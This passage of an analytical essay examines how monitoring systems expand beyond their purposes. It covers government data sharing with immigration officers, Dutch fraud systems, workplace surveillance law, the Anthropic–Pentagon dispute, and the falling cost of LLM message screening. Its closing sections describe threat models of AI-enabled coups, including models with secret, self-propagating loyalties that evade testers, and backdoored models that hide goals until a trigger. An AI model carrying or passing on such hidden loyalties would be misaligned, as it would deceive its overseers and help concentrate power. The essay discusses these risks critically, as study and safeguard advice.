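| Tax addresses | Collecting tax | Criminal exception in the tax code | No |
| Medicaid | Running the programme and checking federal payments | Immigration law | In part |
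| Food aid | Finding ineligible and duplicate claims | Executive Order 14243 | Possible, but not documented |

The tax case is the best documented of the three and the one critics cite most, but it did not start with an anti-fraud system. The agreement is based on section 6103, and its opening paragraph cites a different executive order, which concerns foreign terrorists and the removal of immigrants. Records that people filed to pay tax were later used for another purpose. Congress had allowed this in 1976 under certain conditions, and the IRS failed by ignoring them.

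Officials collected at least some of the Medicaid records to check spending and then used them to find people. The change was also secret until journalists exposed it, so the case meets all three parts of the test for mission creep. The connection to fraud control is only partial because ICE later got access to the programme's ordinary records as well, and it would have a legal right to them even if nobody had run a payment review.

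Nobody has shown that the food-stamp data went to immigration officers. The states' fear that it would was still reasonable, because the department claimed the power to share the records more widely.

Government statements suggest that officials don't draw these distinctions. After Talwani's ruling, Fox News' *Tom Homan draws down 700 federal agents from Minneapolis* quoted a government statement that called information sharing "essential" for identifying who is in the country, finding violent criminals and terrorists, removing people from voter rolls and checking their benefits. Fraud is one of these purposes, and the same joined records would serve all of them.

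Using anti-fraud data for immigration enforcement can weaken fraud control. If immigrants expect a tax return to help ICE find them, some will work for cash and stop filing, and the government will lose the tax and an accurate record of their income. Parents who are afraid to give an address may also avoid claiming benefits their American-born children are entitled to.

### Two Dutch systems

European governments have faced the same pressure to link their records. The Netherlands went further than most with SyRI (System Risk Indication), a system for detecting welfare, tax and labour fraud. A 2014 law let participating agencies pool up to 17 categories of data, including work, fines, property, education, debts and benefits.

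Agencies used SyRI in specific neighbourhoods, usually poor ones. They sent their files to an intermediary, which replaced names with codes, linked the records and ran them through a risk model. It then restored the identities of the people or addresses the model flagged and sent them to government analysts. Anyone still under suspicion after that could go into a register of risk reports for up to two years. People were not told that they were on it.

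This design protected most residents better than handing every file to every agency would have, because investigators saw people's names only after they were flagged. But the government kept the model's criteria secret from both the public and the people in the register, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt.

Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting welfare fraud is a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But they found that the law did not strike a fair balance, because outsiders could not verify how the model worked or whether it treated people in poor neighbourhoods unfairly. The government did not appeal, and it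 stopped using SyRI.

SyRI's data was used for the purpose stated in the law, so there was no mission creep, but the system was still unlawful. Using a joined database only against fraud therefore does not necessarily make it acceptable.

The Dutch tax authority's blacklist was less sophisticated and did more damage. From 2013 the authority kept a database called FSV, in which staff recorded signs of possible fraud. It eventually held details of about 270,000 people. Some were there because of an uninvestigated tip, and others because another public body had asked the authority for information about them. Staff could consult the list when making unrelated decisions. People on it could be refused a payment plan or help with their debts without being told that they were under suspicion.

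An entry on the list had meant that someone might deserve a closer look, but it became a reason to treat that person as a fraudster. The change happened inside a single agency, which never announced it. This is mission creep on a small scale, since the list was still notionally about fraud, but it affected people's debts and livelihoods.

The authority shut the list down in February 2020 after press reports. In 2022, the Dutch data-protection regulator fined the authority €3.7 million, finding that it had no legal basis for the database, kept information far too long and let too many employees see it. The regulator also found that staff had instructions to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance. These problems arose without a complicated algorithm, from a shared list with loose rules for adding names and no procedure for removing them.

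### Checking bank accounts in Britain

The British government chose to leave account data with the banks. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which became law in December 2025, lets the Department for Work and Pensions require banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits, initially Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance.

Suppose a woman on Universal Credit has £20,000 in savings. People with more than £16,000 generally don't qualify, but the department can't see her balance. Under the new law, the department gives her bank the criterion, and the bank searches its own records for accounts that appear to break it. The bank reports her name and account details but can't share what she has bought. Officials must then investigate before they change her payments, because some money, such as certain compensation payments, doesn't count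 towards the limit.

The government expects the Act as a whole to save £1.5 billion over five years. Undeclared savings are a good target for a check of bank data because the rule is clear and the bank's figure is accurate. A bank balance is also far stronger evidence than the averaged incomes used in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Critics rightly object that banks will search the accounts of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, just because they claim a benefit. All such systems need to check a whole population. But the British method limits what the government can do with the results. An official who receives a flag about savings learns one fact about one claimant, and can't use it to work out whom she meets or which union she pays. In the United States, by contrast, ICE received a file of addresses, and only a separate court order stopped the agency from using them.

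Parliament could still loosen the limits. Ministers can add other benefits with its approval, though not the state pension, and they could later ask it to let banks report more than they do now. Either step would require a public vote in Parliament, whereas no such vote took place before unverified tips began to count against Dutch taxpayers.

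## Who controls the monitoring systems and what restrains them

Britain's bank checks restrain officials partly by splitting control between the department, the banks and Parliament. Control over any monitoring system consists of at least six powers:

- choosing whom to watch
- setting the rules for its use
- seeing the results
- changing the model
- switching it off
- auditing how people use it

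An organisation can hold one of these powers without the others. An employer that uses Microsoft's insider-risk software chooses which staff to cover and reads the alerts, but Microsoft decides what the next version can detect.

### How the powers divide in one military system

The US military's use of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, shows the division in unusual detail because Anthropic and the military went to court over it. The military mainly uses Claude through Maven Smart System, software from the data-analysis company Palantir, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). Maven helps officers choose targets and does not monitor staff, but the same six powers apply. The table draws on the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions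 for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to watch | The Pentagon |
| Setting the rules | The Pentagon, within the law and a usage policy that Anthropic writes and the contractor accepts |
| Seeing the results | The Pentagon; Anthropic cannot view its prompts |
| Changing the model | Anthropic trains each new version; the Pentagon and cloud companies test it before use |
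| Switching it off | The Pentagon, which can order contractors to remove it; Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model |
| Auditing its use | Software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores |

Anthropic's limits on military use were therefore only promises in a contract. If an analyst had broken them, the company would not have known unless someone told it.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

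In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

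The refusal on surveillance matters because a lot of surveillance is lawful. US agencies have bought location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. These purchases used to be less intrusive because no agency had enough analysts to read records on millions of people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI changes what is possible in ways the law did not anticipate. Tech Policy Press also describes these stockpiles of data as central to the dispute. None of this shows that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance. OpenAI, which negotiated with the Pentagon at the same time, said the Pentagon considered mass surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

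Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier on national-security grounds, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

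Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018.

### The case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. If every supplier wrote its own limits, the military's options would depend partly on whose software it had bought. Someone worried about power concentration has reason to take this argument seriously, because giving a few AI companies a say over government operations would also concentrate power.

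The Pentagon's Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised practical concerns, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

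Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that government lawyers in court called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware. This is a fair point about all large models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) argued that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the contract and then secretly subverted the system.

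### Two courts, two laws

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the 2010 law, which covers the risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She struck down the designation under that law, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

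Lin relied heavily on the facts in the table above. The government's record did not explain how Anthropic could disable a model it had no access to. The Pentagon's behaviour also didn't match its stated fear. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused in April to suspend it during the case, and upheld it two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains why the ruling doesn't contradict Lin's reading of the 2010 law. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic may have no off-switch for Claude, but it shapes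 how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever.

The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Unlike Lin, it found no retaliation, because in its view the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's opinions. The majority said the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

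Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion. On that reading, an open restriction in a contract would not qualify. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

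Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run for it.

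If Anthropic won completely, a supplier could refuse to support surveillance without the government branding it a security threat. But the government could still buy from a competitor. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI company it likes.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

Within hours, the Pentagon found a competitor to Anthropic, OpenAI. On 28 February OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which describes a deal allowing the military to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The company says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

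The surveillance terms changed almost immediately. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the original contract mentioned only "private information", which left room for data bought from brokers. Wording added on 2 March prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had confirmed its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

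The word "deliberate" makes it unclear how the contract treats incidental monitoring. For example, an analyst could ask the model to find suspicious travel patterns in a foreign data set that happens to include 50,000 Americans, then say that monitoring them was incidental. Tech Policy Press asks how the contract would treat such a case. The new clause also begins "consistent with applicable laws", so lawyers could argue about whether it forbids anything the law allows. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons laws even if they change. But of the laws and policies in the published clauses, only the weapons directive has a date that clearly identifies the current version.

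OpenAI gave up more control over the rules than Anthropic was willing to, but by its own account it kept more technical control. It runs the model in the cloud, operates and updates the filters around it, and has security-cleared engineers working with the government. It could therefore detect some violations that Anthropic could not. But a filter processing a list of names and locations may not be able to determine whether the people are American or how the Pentagon got the data.

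This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic. A supplier that can update its filters while the military is using the model is better able to interfere with an operation than one with no access. The Pentagon accepted that risk from a company that had agreed to the "all lawful purposes" term.

### Fines and orders to stop

When a supplier has little power, restraint has to come from law and from the people being watched. European data-protection law bars the use of personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which an organisation collected it. Such limits rarely stop misuse as it happens. The American tax code also restricts disclosure, but judges enforced that restriction only after the IRS had passed addresses to ICE.

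Restraining monitoring depends heavily on someone discovering it, as the case of the clothing company H&M shows. From at least 2014, managers at its service centre in Nuremberg talked to staff returning from holiday or sick leave, then recorded details of their illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. As many as 50 managers could read the notes, and the company used them in decisions about people's jobs. The practice became known in October 2019 because a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for a few hours. Hamburg's data-protection regulator fined H&M €35.3 million a year later.

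France's regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023. Workers there carried scanners that recorded each task. One indicator flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and another flagged ten minutes or more without a scan. The regulator accepted that Amazon needed live data to run a warehouse, but found it excessive to measure such short pauses and to keep every worker's detailed records for 31 days. Amazon disputed the findings. The fine was almost 3% of the subsidiary's annual turnover and equal to about half an hour of Amazon's worldwide sales.

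Ten months earlier, a court in Hanover had reached nearly the opposite conclusion under the same European law. It let Amazon keep collecting minute-by-minute scanner data at a German warehouse because the company used the data to move staff between tasks and give them feedback. Employers can't easily predict where the limit lies, which weakens its effect on those that want to comply.

A regulator's order to stop using a monitoring system can do more than a fine, because a large company can treat a fine as a cost of business and keep using the system. In February 2024 the British regulator told Serco Leisure and its associated companies to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, and to delete the data they had no legal duty to keep.

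### Works councils and workplace law

Works councils, which employees elect to represent them, can act before monitoring begins. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology capable of monitoring behaviour or performance, and an arbitration panel decides if the two sides can't agree. This gives staff some power over the rules, which staff in most American workplaces lack. For example, a council can insist that a company use door-badge records only to investigate break-ins.

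German courts sometimes back such limits by refusing to consider evidence from monitoring. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use keystroke logs to justify dismissing a web developer, because the employer had installed the software without any concrete suspicion of him. But in 2023 the same court accepted video that allegedly showed a foundry worker leaving before his shift, and ruled that an agreement with the works council could not keep such evidence out of court. These cases show what councils can block, but not whether firms with councils suffer more theft or monitor less overall.

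Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The European Commission's guidance excludes software that infers emotions from written text, so the ban probably doesn't cover tools like Microsoft's, which can scan staff emails for emotional outbursts.

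The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, although many guides say they began in August 2026. Nobody can yet measure their effect. The Act does not cover systems that governments use solely for defence or national security, so it would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's.

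American state laws on workplace monitoring mostly require notice. Since May 2022, New York employers that monitor email, phone or internet use have had to tell new staff in writing and get their acknowledgement. Fines range from $500 for a first offence to $3,000 for a third or later one. An employer that gives notice can monitor as much as before, though the notice helps workers recognise mission creep later.

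Even a simple disclosure rule can fail without enforcement. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used tools the law covers, but the law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so outsiders can't tell who is breaking it.

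Illinois has had more effect with a law that lets people sue. Companies there need written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. In 2022 a jury found that BNSF Railway had violated the law 45,600 times by scanning truck drivers' fingerprints at its gates, and the company later settled for $75 million. The threat of such suits doesn't depend on a regulator's budget. However, the law covers only biometric data, and in 2024 the legislature sharply reduced the damages for repeated scans of the same person.

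### Logs, inspectors and expiry dates

Access logs record who looked at what, but they restrain people only if someone reads them and responds. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) tested one such response at an American hospital, where software had flagged 444 employees for opening patients' records without authorisation. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them and sent nothing to the other 225. Only 2% of those warned did it again, compared with 40% of the rest. The study covered one hospital, and one of the researchers ran a company that sells this kind of software, but the difference is very large. The result is also evidence for monitoring, in this case of people with access to sensitive data.

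Outsiders can expose mission creep if they obtain a monitoring system's logs. Flock Safety runs a network of cameras that read number plates, and police who search it have to enter a reason. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained search logs through public-records requests and found thousands of searches by local police that mentioned immigration. Those searches would have been much harder to identify if officers had entered only "investigation" as the reason. Flock paused its pilot projects with federal immigration and border agencies that August.

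Independent inspection and software changes together produced one of the largest documented reductions in government searches. The FBI can search communications that US intelligence agencies collect while targeting foreigners abroad, including messages to and from Americans. Justice Department reviewers found improper searches for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then changed its software so that staff had to choose to include this data, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year ending November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 5,518 in the year ending November 2024.

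The first figure exaggerates the improvement, because nearly 2 million of those searches came from one investigation into a cyberattack. Justice Department reviewers later learned that a filter in the FBI's software let staff find a particular person's messages without the system counting a search. Still, the fall is far too large for these problems to explain all of it. The example suggests that changing the software's defaults can restrain people who already had written rules.

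Whistleblower clauses also depend on inspectors, who need protection from the people they inspect. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, leaving the board without the quorum it needs for formal decisions.

Expiry dates make a legislature vote again on a power it has granted. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a law with such a date, and Congress renewed the law several times while the programme was secret. After Snowden revealed the programme, the oversight board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. When the law next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date became a restraint only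 once the public knew what the programme did and an independent body had checked whether it worked.

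## Why purposes expand and how control could concentrate as AI improves

The phone-records programme eventually ended, but scholars have several explanations for why monitoring systems gain uses more easily than they lose them. These explanations predict different patterns, so the company and government cases can provide evidence for or against each one.

### Small steps that add up

In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines function creep as a change in a data system's proper work that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Suppose an employer keeps door-badge records to investigate break-ins, then uses them to count how many people work on each floor, then to compare teams, and then to discipline individuals. No step is much larger than the one before, but the security log has become an attendance register. If Koops is right, people will tend to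 object late, because no single step seems big enough to argue about.

The Dutch tax authority's blacklist fits this account well, because its use changed gradually and without an announcement. The transfer of addresses from American tax records to immigration officers is a poor fit, because two departments signed an agreement that became public the same day.

Kornweitz, writing for the AI Now Institute, argues that repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally work rather than an exception, since the ability to take on new functions is one of their main features. That would explain why a college could use homework software to judge a teacher. But repurposing is not automatic. Dutch authorities used the welfare-fraud system SyRI only for the purposes set out in its law until a court ended its use.

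Venkatasubramanian makes a stronger claim in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*. He describes a "surveillance ratchet", in which a company collects data to predict how people will behave, then sells it to others who want to predict something else. The time-tracking apps that sent workers' details to an advertising company are consistent with this. But he also says the ratchet turns in only one direction, which is too strong, since the FBI's searches for Americans fell steeply.

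### Threats that justify exceptions

In securitisation theory, from the study of international relations, the cause lies in how leaders describe a threat. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde developed the best-known version of the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, explains that a leader presents some problem as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed. If the audience rejects it, the leader has made only what E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* calls a "securitising move".

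The theory allows that the threat may be real, but it predicts that new powers will depend more on how persuasively the threat is described than on how much damage it does. The American order creating a task force on fraud fits this prediction because it ties false benefit claims to migration and elections. The 21 states that refused to hand over food-stamp records behaved like an audience that rejects such a description.

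Secret monitoring is harder for the theory to explain. Ikea's French managers paid investigators without first persuading anyone that union members threatened the company's survival. Some later scholars no longer draw a sharp line between normal and exceptional politics, and study everyday security practices. Their approach better fits H&M, where managers wrote up conversations about illness for years without declaring an emergency.

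The review's main criticism is that scholars have no clear test for whether an audience has agreed. There may also be several audiences. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support the invasion of Iraq but won the vote he needed in Parliament. Similarly, an employer usually needs its executives to approve monitoring software, but the staff who will be monitored have no vote without something like a German works council.

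### Powers that outlast emergencies

*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) argues that governments grow in bursts. Interest groups normally block one another's proposals, but in a crisis, frightened people want the government to act, so officials can adopt plans that opponents had blocked. Higgs's example is the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which he describes as mostly a collection of provisions the Justice Department had long wanted.

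He divides the process into five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Retrenchment is real but incomplete. To measure what remains, he compares the government's size after the crisis with the size it would have reached anyway:

ratchet effect = size after the crisis − size on the old trend

For example, suppose an agency monitors ten databases and adds one each year. A crisis raises the number to 30, and five years later it has fallen to 20. On the old trend it would have been 15, so five of the 20 are due to the crisis. A critic who compared 20 with the original ten would blame the crisis for all ten extra databases, though five would have been added anyway.

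The phone-records programme partly supports Higgs. It continued long after the attacks of 2001, but Congress eventually ended it. Pandemic fraud fits less well. The largest US fraud estimates include the pandemic years, but the order telling agencies to open their databases came in 2025, well after the emergency payments had stopped.

Higgs also assumes that the public already looks to government to solve problems, and he expects no ratchet otherwise. He defines a government's "size" as a combination of its scope, power and spending. Nobody can measure that combination exactly, so the theory is difficult to disprove.

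Higgs notes that advocates promote their plans for years so that the plans seem familiar when a crisis comes. This part of his account applies most easily to companies. A vendor that publishes alarming loss figures every year would be well placed to sell to a customer who discovers a thief.

Each of these explanations fits only some cases. Gradual change fits the Dutch blacklist, persuasion fits the fraud orders, and crisis fits the laws of 2001. All of them omit the cost of monitoring people, which has fallen very quickly.

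### What it costs to read everyone's messages

If an employer has 10,000 staff who each send 50 messages a day, they send 500,000 messages in total. Reading them all at 20 seconds a message would take about 2,780 hours, or a full working day for about 350 people.

Language model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. If each message is 200 tokens long, a model has to read 100 million tokens a day. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The employer can stay under that limit by sending a few hundred messages at a time, so reading would cost $10 a day. Having the model write a 20-token verdict on each message would add $5 a day.

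OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna and 100 times as much for GPT-6 Astra. The table assumes 250 working days and an invented salary of $40,000 for each human reader.

| Who reads the messages | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 350 people | $56,000 | $14 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $15 | $3,750 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,500 | $375,000 |

Even the expensive model costs less than ten human readers. Prices vary between suppliers. The software developer Willison notes that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs 15 times as much as the two cheap models, which would make it $225 a day.

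The price has fallen tenfold in about a year. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, the equivalent model in October 2025 cost $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, so the same job would have cost $150 a day. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by about 80% in July 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists large-scale document analysis among the jobs that can now "become economical to run broadly".

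These sums cover only the reading. The employer also has to collect the messages, store them, link them to names and pay for the software around the model. But it pays most of those costs once, however many questions it later asks:

total cost = setting up and running the system + number of uses × cost of reading

Suppose the system costs $500,000 a year to run and the employer uses it to look for data theft. Reading the messages with the cheap model brings the total to $503,750. If a manager then wants to search the same messages for complaints about pay, the second search adds another $3,750, or less than 1%. With human readers, the second search would have cost up to $14 million more, and somebody senior would have had to approve it.

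The second use can be even cheaper. An employer that asks both questions in one pass pays extra only for a slightly longer answer. OpenAI also charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed and still has in temporary storage, so rereading a day's messages could cost $1.

Checking the results is still expensive. If the model flags 1% of messages, it produces 5,000 flags a day, and checking them at five minutes each would occupy 52 people full-time. That expense gives the employer a reason to limit what it looks for, but also to stop checking the flags.

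Investigating one person avoids this problem, so the uses most open to abuse are among the cheapest. An employee who sends 50 messages a day produces 2.5 million tokens a year, which the cheap model can read for 25 cents and a human would need almost nine working days to read. A manager who wants material on a critic doesn't need an accurate detector, because he can read the ten most damaging messages himself.

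A low price means that budget limits no longer force an organisation to decide whether a new use of the data is worth it. The low price doesn't change the law or give anyone a motive to misuse the data.

### Why leaders have needed cooperation

Budgets have restrained the powerful partly because surveillance required so many workers. Rulers and executives also need many people for most other things they do, and those people can resist. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can lose files on purpose, and accountants can resign or call a journalist.

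A simple model shows why numbers matter. If a plan needs *n* people, and each has an independent probability *q* of exposing it, then:

P(nobody exposes it) = (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a plan involves 500 people and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the plan stays secret only 0.7% of the time. If monitoring frightens people enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the plan stays secret 61% of the time. If the leader instead replaces all but five of the people with obedient software, it stays secret 95% of the time without any monitoring.

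Monitoring and automation weaken the same check in different ways. Monitoring makes refusal riskier for each person because it helps leaders find out who leaked or who is organising others. Automation reduces the number of people who have the chance to refuse. People's decisions also affect one another, so one resignation can encourage others and one punishment can silence a whole department.

The formula is the same for a corrupt plan and a legitimate secret, such as a protected witness's new identity. A security team that reduces leaks of legitimate secrets may also make corrupt plans less likely to be exposed. Refusal isn't always admirable either. A clerk who takes bribes fails to do what his superiors ask, and officials who block an elected government's policies can undermine democracy.

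Refusal is also a weaker check if the leader can replace whoever refuses. The acting head of the American tax agency resigned over the agreement with immigration officers, but the agency still sent those officers addresses four months later.

### A bureaucracy that cannot refuse

*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Barak, 2026) applies this argument to government offices. Barak works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, shortly after the company agreed to supply the Pentagon. He notes that authoritarian regimes needed large, obedient bureaucracies. In East Germany, about 1% of the population informed for the Stasi in addition to its full-time staff, and the KGB repeatedly purged its own ranks to keep them loyal.

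Barak imagines that the government replaces the tax agency's staff with AI agents that don't leak and that obey whoever controls their training or instructions. The agency's leaders then order investigations of their political enemies, at a scale that human staff would have noticed and perhaps resisted. The government already has police to enforce its decisions, so this doesn't require robots, nor does it require brilliant AI. Barak thought in March 2026 that existing models could automate much of the agency's work, or were close to being able to.

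He adds that well-behaved agents might not prevent the abuse. A human auditor who reads the news may realise that the people she is auditing all criticised the president. An AI agent that handles one file and then stops lacks that context. Suppose 300 agents each receive the file of one opposition donor, and each file contains a real irregularity. Selecting those donors for audit would still be persecution, even though every audit could be correct.

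The scenario assumes that the leaders can replace most of the staff, that the agents lack either the information or the training to object, and that no outsider can see who is under investigation. The last assumption is the easiest to break. If 10% of taxpayers with similar irregularities give money to the opposition, a fair selection of 300 would include about 30 donors. An inspector who saw 300 donors on the full list would know immediately that this was not a coincidence. Barak argues that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance, but oversight here requires someone independent to have access to the list.

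Barak's scenario is among the AI power-concentration scenarios closest to the documented cases. The Nixon White House's "enemies list" shows that the motive has existed before. The idea that a government would automate such an agency and leave it without effective inspection is still a forecast.

### How a few people could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a more extreme outcome in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

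They identify three things that would make a coup easier. AI systems that openly obey one leader could replace soldiers and officials. AI systems could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

One of their scenarios combines all three, with the head of an AI project as the plotter. It runs roughly as follows:

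1. The project trains AI systems that can do its researchers' work and that follow its head's instructions.
2. He replaces most of the human researchers, so few people can see how the project builds its next model.
3. He tells the systems to give that model a hidden loyalty to him. A rule that AI must obey the law may not stop this, because it might not be illegal.
4. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor. Outside testers have weaker AI and fail to detect it.
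5. The military buys robots and drones that run on these models.
6. He orders the machines to surround the seat of government, and the generals can't countermand him.

A head of state might not need secrecy to stage a coup. In a military crisis, he could insist as commander-in-chief that autonomous weapons obey his orders, and engineers might not have specified what the weapons should do when an order is illegal. Plotters could also hack an army's robots or secretly build new ones. They would not need to control the whole military. According to Forethought, past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

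Monitoring has a larger role in the slower route, where an elected leader removes checks on his own power. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and prosecute opponents for offences that everyone commits. He could also replace reluctant officials in the bodies meant to restrain him, such as electoral commissions.

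The argument assumes AI capabilities far beyond those of April 2025, and most of the routes it describes require armies or governments to hand over critical work to machines. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no military has replaced its soldiers with robots that one person commands. The argument doesn't require a single leading AI company, an already authoritarian country, or AI systems with goals of their own.

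Some steps also have more evidence behind them than others. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears, which makes secret loyalties plausible. Forethought acknowledged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that detection methods would improve too. The plan could also fail at any step, for instance if the plotter still needs a researcher who then reports him. These are reasons to doubt any particular scenario, but weaker reasons to ignore the general point that fewer people would be in a position to stop such a plan.

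### Monitoring the people in charge

Much of what Forethought recommends is insider-threat monitoring aimed at AI companies' own leaders. It says companies should log how their staff use powerful models and review the logs for attempts to tamper with the models. Nobody should be able to use a model without its safeguards unless several people approve. Different teams should control different stages of development, and at least two people should review every piece of code.

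The company should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. Security must hold even against senior executives, because they are best able to demand an exception.

Ordinary security concerns support this advice. In the fraud examiners' cases, owners and executives caused a median loss more than nine times that of ordinary employees. Watching junior staff closely while exempting leaders is therefore a poor way to prevent theft, and it also helps concentrate power.

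Leaders can often cancel controls that bind them. Forethought accepts this but argues that the controls would still help. A government can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself. Other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and a safeguard that barely slows down work is hard to portray as a nuisance. Many leaders might also seize power only if it were easy, so a modest obstacle could prevent some attempts.

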